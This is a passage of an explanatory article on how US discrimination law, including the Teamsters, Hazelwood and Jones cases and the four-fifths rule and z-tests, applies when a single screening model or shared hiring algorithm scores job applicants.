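# When One AI Model Makes Every Decision: Isolated and Systemic Discrimination in Law

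## What isolated and systemic discrimination mean when one model decides

US discrimination law limits the grounds on which an organisation may turn a person away. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies similar rules to those who sell, let or finance homes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces the two employment statutes. Workers and applicants can also sue, but must usually file a charge with the agency first.

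Courts have long distinguished a single biased decision from discrimination across an organisation. A supervisor who refuses one promotion because of the candidate's race breaks the law once, while a company that routinely does so faces a larger case, with different evidence and wider remedies. The distinction developed in workplaces where many people made the decisions, and where one manager's prejudice was weak evidence of another's. Many employers now use a statistical model to score every job applicant, and one company may supply such models to many employers.

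### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. The EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* describes a suit against Allen Theatres, a cinema chain whose president allegedly forced a theatre manager to retire because he was 73. The suit also challenged a companywide rule that ended family health cover once employees reached 65 and qualified for Medicare. Both claims allege disparate treatment because age was the reason each time, but the forced retirement affected one man, while the insurance rule applied to every employee who reached 65. The company settled for $250,000.

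Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful, even without a bad motive, if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the organisation cannot adequately justify it. Suppose a warehouse asks every applicant to lift a heavy crate overhead, and women fail far more often than men. The test is unlawful if the employer cannot show that the job requires that kind of lifting, or if a different test would work equally well and exclude fewer women. The gap between the two pass rates is called adverse impact, and it is evidence for a claim. US agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to judge whether such a gap is large enough to matter.

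Software can fall under either theory. An employer who has a model built to weed out older applicants commits disparate treatment. If an employer buys a model in good faith but it recommends far fewer Black applicants, the problem is disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's survey of the agency's cases, lists "technology-based selection tools" among the neutral practices that the EEOC formerly challenged as disparate impact. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) now rules out any new disparate impact lawsuits by the agency, which leaves such claims to others.

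### How a screening model produces a decision

A screening model turns information about an applicant into a number, and a further rule turns that number into an outcome. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, using records from 2018 to 2022 of the hiring-software company pymetrics. Applicants for a job played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics had designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software converted their play into numerical features, and the model for that job used these to produce a score between 0 and 1. The system labelled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those who scored below it "do not recommend".

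Pymetrics was the vendor, which builds and supplies the model, and the employer was the deployer, which uses it. The employer also helped shape the model by choosing at least 50 of its current employees in the role, whose game results served as the examples of success. Random profiles from the pymetrics database served as the contrast, and the model learned whatever separated the two sets. If the chosen employees come mostly from one group, a style of play common in that group can start to count as a sign of a good hire, even though race and sex are not among the inputs. Pymetrics tried to remove such effects from its models before employers used them.

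Hiring systems use scores in different ways. Some pymetrics clients preferred three colour-coded categories or five bands to a plain yes or no. Other systems rank the applicants, so an applicant's result also depends on who else applied, whereas with a fixed cut-off it depends only on the applicant's own score.

A recruiter can still open the file of someone the model marked down, but the average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, and nobody reads that many by hand. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They infer this from the volume of applications and do not have records of what recruiters did, so the assumption is probably safer for a large graduate scheme than for a small office. Earlier research they cite found that, in smaller pools, applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist between 18% and 31%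 of the time.

Unlike human interviewers, the pymetrics models were also deterministic, so the same model always gave the same score to the same features. The company kept an applicant's game results and reused them for any other job that used pymetrics within the next 330 days, so a poor performance carried over to applications with other employers.

### Suing alone, in a class or in a collective

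A rejected applicant can sue alone or bring a class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first approve the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Among other things, the claimants must show a common question, which is an issue whose answer settles a central part of every member's claim at once. In the usual class action for money, everyone who fits the class description is a member unless they opt out.

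The Age Discrimination in Employment Act borrows its procedure from federal wage law, under which people bring a collective action that each member must join in writing. This is a handicap when software rejects applicants, because someone who receives a form email has little reason to suspect a model, let alone a biased one. A class action can include these applicants before they know they have a claim, but a collective action can include them only after they receive notice and return a form.

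The EEOC can avoid both routes because it can seek relief for a whole group of victims without meeting the requirements of Rule 23, as its Systemic Task Force pointed out (EEOC, 2006).

### The EEOC's definition of systemic discrimination

The agency's definition of systemic cases also comes from that 2006 report. The task force, an internal group set up to improve the handling of large cases, defined them as "pattern or practice, policy and/or class cases" with a "broad impact on an industry, profession, company, or geographic location". The EEOC's *Strategic Plan 2026–2030*, which the EEOC (2026) announced on 26 August with immediate effect, still uses almost exactly the same wording, with "area" in place of "location".

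The definition is broad. Because of the "and/or," a case can qualify through a policy alone, without proof that anyone meant harm, and a broad effect within a single company is enough. The EEOC's undated "Systemic Enforcement" page lists the use of an algorithm to sort applications among the practices that may involve systemic discrimination, along with word-of-mouth recruitment and physical ability tests.

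The EEOC does not treat a case as systemic just because it has several victims. The agency's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026) lists 94 discrimination lawsuits filed in fiscal 2025. Of these, 59 sought relief for individuals, 29 had multiple victims but were not systemic, and six were systemic. The systemic total was low partly because for much of that year the Commission lacked the quorum it needs to approve such suits; it had filed 13 in fiscal 2021. The new strategic plan directs the systemic programme towards complex cases that affect ten or more people. The agency uses this threshold to prioritise its work, not to define systemic discrimination, and the older web page states that systemic discrimination can affect small numbers too.

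The label "systemic" also has limited legal force. The agency describes it as an internal designation that guides an investigation, and does not routinely tell the parties when it uses the label. Title VII itself uses the phrase "pattern or practice". A court ruling on a hiring model will want to know which legal theory the claimant relies on, and calling the model's bias systemic does not identify one.

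### Three meanings of "systemic"

People who call a biased model systemic may have any of three things in mind.

One meaning of "systemic" is that the same rule applies to everyone. A step at the entrance to a building stops every wheelchair user, whatever the architect intended, and a scoring formula can work the same way. The EEOC quotes a similar definition on its web page: "bias that is built into systems, originating in the way work is organized". But a uniform rule isn't discriminatory in itself, because a formula applied to all applicants may select every group at the same rate.

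Lawyers more often use "systemic discrimination" to mean regular, intentional discrimination, the "pattern or practice" of Title VII, which the Supreme Court in *Teamsters v. United States* described as an employer's standard operating procedure. In a case in the EEOC's litigation report, the owner of the Landmark Dodge car dealerships allegedly believed that women do not make good salespeople and that men do not work well in the office. From the autumn of 2017 until at least April 2019, the company hired no women to sell cars and no men for the office jobs. Its managers needed no formula and applied the policy themselves, one applicant at a time. The discrimination was systemic because of the purpose behind the decisions and the regularity with which managers carried it out.

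The remaining meaning concerns many organisations turning away the same people or groups. Computer scientists and philosophers usually mean this one. They use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. This may lead to what they call systemic rejection, in which every organisation a person applies to turns them down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recalls the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil made known. One employer after another rejected Behm, who eventually learned that all of them used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently picked up on a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider exclusion on this scale unfair to the people excluded, even if the algorithm is accurate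 overall.

Whether sharing an algorithm shuts more people out is disputed. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of jobs does not change when employers switch to a common model, so the number of people left without one should not change much either. They imagine three candidates and two firms that hire one person each, in turn. If both firms use the same ranking, a given candidate ends up jobless only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the candidate ends up jobless in 12 of them. The risk is one in three in both cases, provided every ranking is equally likely. Under a shared ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up from the first.

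The argument is sound about who finally gets a job when firms work down a ranked list, but it is less reassuring about screening. A candidate whom a shared model scores below a fixed cut-off fails at every firm that uses both, and is never a runner-up at any of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is worth little to someone who does not get the job. They also accept that a shared algorithm will probably exclude different people, even if it does not exclude more people.

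Whether a single shared algorithm is worse for protected groups than a mixture depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each algorithm would rank one group or another at the very bottom, a single shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might leave every group some openings. If none is that extreme, a single shared algorithm cannot exclude an entire group, but a mixture still could by accident. Repeated exclusion can also affect people outside protected groups. No statute specifically protects people who are slow at online games, for example, so discrimination law helps them only if their slowness is linked to something like age or disability.

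A single model can therefore be systemic in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose a hospital builds a model for its own nursing jobs and finds that it selects every group at the same rate. The hospital applies one rule to everyone, with no intentional discrimination and no other employer involved. If its recruiters then routinely discard the model's recommendations for applicants over 50, the hospital is discriminating intentionally and as a regular practice, although the score treats old and young alike. If forty other hospitals license the model and use the same cut-off, an applicant who falls below it at one will fall below it at all of them. This can happen even if nobody intended it and no protected group does worse than any other.

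## Teamsters v. United States: discrimination as standard procedure

The test for a pattern or practice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The employer, T.I.M.E.-D.C., was a freight carrier with 51 terminals in 26 states and three Canadian provinces. Its line drivers hauled goods long distances between terminals and earned more than its city drivers, who worked locally, and its servicemen, who looked after the trucks. The government accused the company of keeping Black workers and workers then officially classed as "Spanish-surnamed" out of the line-driver jobs.

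### The evidence against the trucking company

The government relied on the company's workforce figures for March 1971, shortly after it had filed its companywide suit:

| Group | All employees | Line drivers | Share of the group who were line drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 314 | 8 | 2.5% |
| Spanish-surnamed | 257 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Everyone else | 5,901 | 1,815 | 30.8% |

All eight of the company's Black line drivers had joined after the litigation began. In Atlanta, where just over half of the city's residents were Black, the company's 57 line drivers were all white.

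The company objected that comparisons with the local population did not show who was fit and qualified to drive a truck, or who lived near a terminal. But the gap was just as plain among the company's own drivers. Of the white drivers, 62% had line-driver jobs, against 7% of the Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. The company also argued that low staff turnover had kept its line drivers almost all white, as they had been when Title VII took effect in July 1965. But it hired hundreds of line drivers over the next three and a half years, and none of them was Black. The disparities were so large that the Court did not need the standard-deviation tests that judges apply to closer cases.

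Witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents, and in some of them managers openly stated a motive that the figures could only suggest. In Los Angeles, a city driver named George Taylor asked about moving to line driving, and the terminal manager replied that he did not feel the company was "ready for this right now". In Denver, a personnel officer told Feliberto Trujillo, a dockworker, that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano.

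### What the Court required

The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure—the regular rather than the unusual ...", and not just a matter of isolated, accidental or sporadic acts. Because the government alleged disparate treatment, it also had to prove that the discrimination was purposeful. The Court called proof of motive "critical", though it accepted that judges can sometimes infer a motive from the difference in treatment alone.

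The Court set no minimum number of incidents. It gave "pattern or practice" its ordinary meaning and relied on Senator Hubert Humphrey's explanation to Congress in 1964. One of Humphrey's examples was a motel chain that discriminated across much of its system. Another was a number of companies in the same line of business that each discriminated, so a pattern can involve more than one employer. That could matter when many employers license the same hiring model, but buying from the same vendor does not prove that each employer discriminates.

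### The two stages of the trial

At the first stage, the government must prove that the discriminatory policy existed, but not that each person it wants to help was a victim. Once it has made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, the employer can try to show that the evidence is inaccurate or insignificant. For instance, the disparity might date from before the law took effect, or the employer might have made too few decisions to reveal a regular practice. If the employer's answer fails, the court can find a violation and immediately issue orders about future conduct, such as an injunction or a requirement to keep records and file reports.

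The second stage decides what individual victims receive. The court presumes that discrimination explains every rejection of a group member while the policy was in force. Each person need only show that they applied for the job and did not get it. The employer must then prove that it had a lawful reason for rejecting that person, and the government can respond that the stated reason is a pretext. People who never applied have a harder task, because they must prove that they would have applied if they had not known about the discrimination.

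Someone who sues over a single rejection gets no such presumption. Normally that person must show that they were qualified for a vacancy, and that the employer turned them down and kept looking for similarly qualified candidates. The employer then need only offer a legitimate reason, and the claimant must convince the court that the real reason was discrimination. The Supreme Court shifted the burden after proof of a pattern because any one rejection is then more likely to be part of the pattern, and because the employer has the records and knows best why it acted.

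The trial judge in the trucking case sorted the affected workers by the strength of their evidence. Thirty had convincing proof of harm, and four had probably suffered some harm. There was no evidence either way for more than 300 others, and the judge gave them no backdated seniority. Under the Supreme Court's approach, that lack of evidence counts against the company, at least for workers who applied for a line-driver job after Title VII took effect.

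### Who can bring a pattern claim

Congress originally gave the Attorney General the power to bring pattern-or-practice suits. In 1972 it transferred the power to bring them against private employers to the EEOC, which joined the trucking case two years later. The Department of Justice has continued to sue public employers, including New York City in 2007 over its firefighter exams.

Private claimants can use the same method of proof in a class action, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in a footnote to *Cooper v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond* (1984). In an individual's case, the court looks for the reason behind one decision. Evidence of the employer's general practice can still help show whether its stated reason is genuine.

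### Individual claims without a pattern

*Cooper* concerned the Richmond bank's branch in Charlotte, North Carolina, which employed about 400 people. The EEOC and four employees alleged that the branch denied promotions to Black staff. The trial judge found a pattern of discrimination in pay grades 4 and 5 but none above them. The judge also found that the bank had discriminated against two of the four employees, Sylvia Cooper and Constance Russell, who both worked above grade 5.

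An appeals court overturned all of these findings. Only two employees in grades 4 and 5 had testified to discrimination in promotion, and the court thought that two incidents would not establish a pattern even if both had happened. It contrasted them with the 40 incidents in the trucking case. It also held that other employees, among them Phyllis Baxter, could not bring their own claims, because they belonged to the class that had lost.

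The Supreme Court reversed that last ruling. Baxter and the others could not argue again that the bank had a general practice of discrimination, but each could still try to prove that they had been denied a promotion because of their race. The trial judge's findings about Cooper and Russell, though later overturned, showed that the two kinds of claim can have different outcomes without contradiction. The Court compared an employer that discriminates against some individuals, but not as a general practice, to a piece of fruit that is bruised but not "rotten to the core".

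The Court's caution about generalising from one incident makes sense when people make the decisions. A manager who passes over one Black employee may treat the next one fairly, and a colleague may never discriminate. A fixed scoring model is more predictable. If it marks down one applicant for a gap in employment, it will probably mark down others for the same thing, and an expert can check by running it again. Showing that discrimination was regular, as *Teamsters* requires, is therefore easier against a model than against a branch full of managers, though proving purpose may be no easier. Whether everyone affected can sue as one class is a separate question, which the Court took up in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

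### iTutorGroup's alleged age limit

A discriminatory purpose is easiest to see when someone has written the discrimination into the code. The EEOC alleged this in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York that ended in a consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The defendants were three related companies that recruited tutors in the United States to teach English to students in China. According to the complaint, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell quotes, their software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC counted more than 200 qualified applicants whom the companies turned away in early 2020.

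One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. According to the complaint, as reported by the trade publication HR Dive, she entered her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later she submitted the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

Seyfarth points out that the software in this case, as the complaint described it, only asked for a date of birth and compared it with a cutoff, although many reports called the case the EEOC's first about discrimination by artificial intelligence. Such a rule meets both parts of the *Teamsters* test. It is regular because the software applies it to every applicant, and it is intentional because somebody had to choose the ages and type them in, so nobody needs to infer a motive from hiring figures.

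When software applies an explicit age cutoff, two applications that differ only in birth date but get different results are strong evidence of how it treats every other applicant of the rejected applicant's age. If a recruiter had read the two applications, the different results might have come from a change of mood or a new vacancy. The employer would also be in a weak position at the second stage if the software rejected people before anyone had looked at their qualifications, because the employer would then have to find a lawful reason for each rejection afterward.

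The companies denied the allegations and argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination statute does not protect. They settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations or the defense. By then they had stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If they start again, the decree forbids them to ask for a birth date before making a job offer. It also bans screening by sex, although the EEOC had sued only over age. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the decree lasts five years or until three years after hiring resumes, whichever is later.

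### A learned model that nobody meant to discriminate

Suppose a retailer trains a model on its best current sales staff, most of whom are young, and the model gives applicants over 50 low scores at every store. The low scores are as regular as a coded age limit and may shut out as many people. But if nobody at the retailer or its vendor wanted that result, the discrimination is not purposeful, so a pattern-or-practice claim fails and the applicants have to rely on disparate impact.

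The trucking case also involved a regular practice adopted without discriminatory intent. Under the union contract, a city driver who moved to line driving lost all his seniority for purposes such as layoffs and started again at the bottom. The lower courts held this unlawful because it discouraged transfers and so preserved the effects of earlier discrimination. The Supreme Court upheld the seniority system. The company and the union had negotiated and maintained it without any illegal purpose, and most of the workers it discouraged were white. The system is only partly comparable to a hiring model, because Title VII gives genuine seniority systems special protection.

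A learned model also makes it harder to infer motive from numbers. The Court treated a large racial imbalance as "often a telltale sign of purposeful discrimination" when the employer cannot explain it. If managers at many terminals hire only white drivers, prejudice is the natural explanation. When a model produces the imbalance, the employer can point to its training data as another explanation. Claimants therefore need evidence about who chose the examples of success, what those people knew about the examples, and why they set the cutoff where they did. A manager who deliberately left older employees out of the training examples would be discriminating as intentionally as one who set an age limit.

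### Keeping a model after learning of its disparity

The case is harder when the retailer audits its model, discovers the gap and keeps using it. Employers can cite *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state's preference for military veterans even though it disadvantaged women. The Court accepted that the harm was foreseeable, but held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it. A retailer that keeps the model because it predicts sales well, and regrets the effect on older applicants, is acting in spite of the harm.

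Treating knowledge as intent would also cause practical problems. Employers that checked their models would run a greater legal risk than those that avoided finding out. The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact would also shrink, since any employer that kept a practice after receiving a complaint about it would count as discriminating on purpose.

Claimants can fairly reply that *Feeney* was a constitutional challenge to a statute, not a Title VII case, and that even its definition covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action. Renewing a model's licence after a bad audit reaffirms the choice, and a court can then ask why the employer renewed it. If the model hardly predicts sales and the vendor has offered a version with a smaller gap at the same price, an employer that refuses will struggle to give an innocent reason. *Teamsters* allows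 a court to infer motive from such circumstances.

The litigation over New York's firefighter exams raised this problem before hiring models were common. The fire department set a pass mark on its written exams and then ranked the applicants who passed, much as a scoring system might. The Department of Justice challenged the exams for their disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, and the Vulcan Society, an organisation of Black firefighters, added a claim of intentional discrimination. According to the legal research service Midpage, the trial judge ruled against the city on intent by summary judgment, without a trial, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that ruling in 2013. The finding of disparate impact was not challenged on appeal (Second Circuit, 2013).

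DCI Consulting, which advises employers, thought the main issue was whether knowingly using tests with adverse impact and doubtful validity could amount to a pattern or practice, and that a divided panel had said no, at least for now. That overstates the result, because vacating a summary judgment does not decide the employer's motive. The personnel association IPMA-HR read the decision more narrowly, as allowing an employer to answer a pattern claim with any evidence that it did not intend to discriminate.

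The narrower reading fits better with *Feeney* and *Teamsters*. Knowing about a disparity is evidence of intent but does not by itself amount to intent. The evidence becomes stronger as the employer's other reasons for keeping the model become weaker.

### Errors that affect one applicant

Some mistakes remain isolated even when one model scores everybody. Under the reasoning in *Cooper*, an employer cannot excuse a specific act of discrimination by showing that its model selects every group at the same rate, and one bad decision does not prove that the model is biased.

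- A parser, the software that extracts information from a résumé, may stumble over an unusual layout and lose an applicant's degree. This is bad luck and not discrimination, unless the fault has some connection with a protected trait. If the parser fails on every degree from a Nigerian university, the problem is regular, and applicants could challenge it as a disparate impact by national origin.
- A clerk may attach someone else's test result to an applicant's file. The model then works exactly as designed and produces the wrong answer for one person.
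- A recruiter may override a recommendation because the candidate is Black. The candidate has an individual claim of disparate treatment, and the favourable score is useful evidence for it. It would take many such overrides to establish a pattern.
- An applicant with a hand tremor may ask for an untimed version of a game and meet with a refusal. That disability claim depends on what the applicant requested and how the employer responded. If the employer refuses all such requests as a matter of policy, the refusal is no longer isolated, even though applicants' needs differ.

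Rerunning the model can help show whether the fault lies in the applicant's file or in the model. An investigator can restore the missing degree or the correct test result, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the next step is to look for the same fault in other applicants' files. Rerunning the model will not uncover the other two problems. An override does not appear in the score, and a refused accommodation appears only as a poor performance, so the investigator has to read the recruiters' notes and correspondence.

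## Hazelwood and Jones v. City of Boston: the statistics courts accept

When a freight company in a half-Black city employs 57 line drivers and all of them are white, a court can rule out chance without a formula. Most gaps are smaller, and an employer that treats everyone fairly will still hire fewer Black candidates than expected in some years and more in others. Judges needed a way to tell chance from bias, and they took it from a Texas criminal case about juries.

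### Castaneda v. Partida: measuring a gap in standard deviations

A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary in 1972. After his conviction, he argued that the county discriminated against Mexican-Americans when it chose grand juries. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, but only 39% (339 of 870) of the people it summoned over 11 years.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared this record with a random draw. On average, 870 residents drawn at random would include about 688 Mexican-Americans. Any single draw would land somewhat above or below that number, and the standard deviation measures how far it typically strays. The formula comes from the binomial distribution, which describes repeated draws with two possible outcomes:

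standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of people selected and p is the group's share of the pool. For Hidalgo County, the standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The county had summoned 349 fewer Mexican-Americans than expected, a gap of roughly 29 standard deviations. The Court put the probability of such a result by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ and ruled for Partida.

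Lawyers still use a convention from a footnote in *Hazelwood*. The Court wrote that, with large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. A random process produces a gap of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5% of the time, and a gap of more than three about 0.3% of the time. The Court's wording is imprecise because any number greater than three is also greater than two, as the First Circuit noted in a footnote in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Most federal courts have settled on 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 5% probability.

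Statisticians call this percentage the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the selection were random. Lawyers often mistake it for the probability that the employer is innocent.

Chief Justice Warren Burger objected in dissent that the Court should have compared the grand jurors with the people eligible to serve, who had to be literate, among other things. The majority answered with a second calculation, limited to residents aged 25 or over who had some schooling. Of these, 65% were Mexican-American, and the probability of summoning so few Mexican-Americans by chance was still less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

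### Hazelwood: 15 teachers and two labour markets

The choice of pool mattered a great deal in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The district, in northern St. Louis County, Missouri, let its principals hire whichever teachers they thought "most competent", and they gave weight to qualities such as personality, appearance and poise. The district hired its first Black teacher in 1969. Title VII began to cover public employers in March 1972, and over the next two school years Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black.

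The government compared those hires with all teachers in the city and county of St. Louis, 15.4% of whom were Black. The school district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. In the rest of the county the figure was 5.7%. The binomial formula gives very different results for the two pools:

| Comparison pool | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall | Gap in standard deviations |
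|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62.4 | 7.3 | 47.4 | 6.5 |
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

Chance does not believably explain the 15 hires if the pool includes the city, but if the city is excluded, the gap falls short of even the lower threshold. The Supreme Court declined to choose between the two pools and sent the case back to the trial judge to consider how far the city's policy had changed its own staff, whether the city had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and how many of the city's Black teachers would have preferred a suburban job.

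The Court thought the right figure might well lie between the two. Hazelwood needed the judge to accept almost all of its argument about the city, because the gap exceeds two standard deviations if the pool is 6.1% Black and three if it is 7.7% Black. Some other districts in the county had teaching staffs that were 10% Black, and a pool with that percentage would put the gap at 4.2 standard deviations.

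Justice John Paul Stevens would have ruled for the government without another trial, partly because a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city when it hired them. He added that even the district's own figure implied 23 Black hires, but it had made only 15. One of his law clerks calculated that chance would produce such a shortfall only about 5% of the time. That is a one-tailed probability, which counts only shortfalls. A two-tailed test also counts equally large surpluses, which roughly doubles the probability, so the choice of test can decide a close case.

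Justice William Brennan agreed with Stevens that the 5.7% figure could not clear the district of discrimination. At most, the figure failed to add support to the government's other evidence. A gap of 1.7 standard deviations, though weak evidence of discrimination, is not evidence that the district hired fairly.

The result also depended on which hiring decisions were counted. Hazelwood had 1,107 teachers at the end of the 1972–73 school year, and 16 of them were Black. Even if only 5.7% of the hiring pool was Black, the expected number would be 63, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. But the district had hired many of those teachers before Title VII applied to it, and under *Teamsters* an employer may use that fact to rebut the statistics.

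The best comparison would have been with the actual applicants. In 1972–73, 2,373 people applied for 282 vacancies. But the district's forms had stopped asking about race about ten years earlier, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could still count the Black applicants. The Court said that applicant data would be "very relevant". In an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Justice Byron White expressed reservations about the majority's relative neglect of these data.

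### The four-fifths rule and the two-sample z-test

A screening model leaves the record that Hazelwood lacked, because the software stores every applicant and every result. If the applicants' race or sex is also known, an expert can compare the groups directly and has no need to estimate a labour market. The comparison starts with each group's selection rate:

selection rate = members of the group selected ÷ members of the group who applied

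impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. If an employer hires 14% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, the impact ratio is 0.7, so the employer fails the test.

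The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, so experts add a two-sample z-test. It measures the gap between two selection rates in standard deviations:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 20% and 14% give a z of 1.1, which chance could easily explain. With 1,000 in each group, the same rates give a z of 3.6.

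Under the guidelines, a gap that fails the four-fifths rule may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, and one that passes may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Bommasani and colleagues applied both tests to the pymetrics data and counted a gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They also left out any job for which fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

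Testing many jobs also produces false alarms. If an expert tests 100 jobs in which every group has the same chance, about five will show a statistically significant gap by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs it flags. They acknowledge that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency can choose to investigate the employers that look worst.

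### Jones v. City of Boston: a small gap in a large sample

Starting in 1999, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Officers who failed lost their jobs unless they accepted treatment and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them dismissed officers, denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives in hair types common among Black people.

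Few officers of any race failed the drug test. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets (1.3%) were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on white officers and cadets (0.3%). The city could describe this as a difference of one percentage point, while the claimants could say that Black officers were almost five times as likely to fail.

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, but it does not specify whether selection here means passing the test or failing it. Black officers passed at a rate of 98.7% and white officers at 99.7%, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.99, well above four-fifths. White officers failed at about a fifth of the Black officers' rate, far below four-fifths. The trial judge used the pass rates and ruled for the city without a trial.

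The First Circuit overturned that decision on the disparate impact claim. The department's experts had put the eight-year gap at 7.14 standard deviations (the z-test above gives about 7.5), and the gap exceeded 1.96 standard deviations in three of the eight individual years. The court held that this was enough for a prima facie case, and that claimants did not also have to show practical significance, meaning a gap large enough to matter.

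The judges saw some merit in requiring practical significance, because a tiny gap is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination and an employer may struggle to find another test that would make it smaller. But they knew of no generally accepted measure of practical significance, and they thought the importance of a gap depends partly on its consequences for the people affected. Labeling an officer a drug user and dismissing him, for example, is worse than giving him a slightly lower mark on one part of a promotion exam.

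They also showed that the four-fifths rule can give badly wrong results. A force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that dismissed 90 Black officers and no white ones would pass, because 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs. If it instead dismissed nobody and gave a pay rise to 12 white officers and three Black ones, it would fail, because the rates would be 1% and 0.6%.

Another part of the ruling bears on software that scores everyone the same way. One claimant, Clararise Bristow, had applied to join the department and lost her offer after failing the test. The city argued that she could not rely on figures for serving officers, but the court disagreed because she had taken the same test. An applicant might use this reasoning to bring in results from other employers that run the same model, although everyone in the Boston case dealt with a single department.

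The city also objected to adding the eight years together because many officers had taken the test repeatedly, so their results were not independent. The court rejected the objection only because the city had not developed it properly. The objection could matter more for hiring software, where a vendor may reuse one set of game results for several applications. An expert who counts each of those applications as independent evidence will overstate z.

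The claimants had not yet won, because the questions of justification and alternatives remained. The First Circuit considered both in a second ruling in 2016. It found the hair test job-related but left a jury to decide whether the department should have used random urine tests to catch false positives, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice*.

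### Courts that also look at the size of the gap

Other appeals courts have been less willing to rely on statistical significance alone. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact in a gap that was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude". The defence lawyers Maatman and Riley (2014) contrasted *Jones* with the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), which also gave weight to practical significance. DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*, however, cites *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001) as an earlier decision that took an approach similar to the First Circuit's in *Jones*.

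Stenger (2015) criticized *Jones* in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* and argued for requiring practical significance. Critics of the decision can also cite the guide to statistics that federal judges use, now in its fourth edition as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The previous edition, which the First Circuit quoted, advised that if a disparity is negligible "there is no reason to worry about statistical significance".

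The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule are losing official support. The Department of Justice concluded in June 2026 that their approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, and on 31 July the federal personnel office removed them from its regulations, as NT Lakis reported. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not remove the standard-deviation test, which rests on court decisions, including *Castaneda*, which predates the guidelines.

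### What happens when one model makes a million decisions

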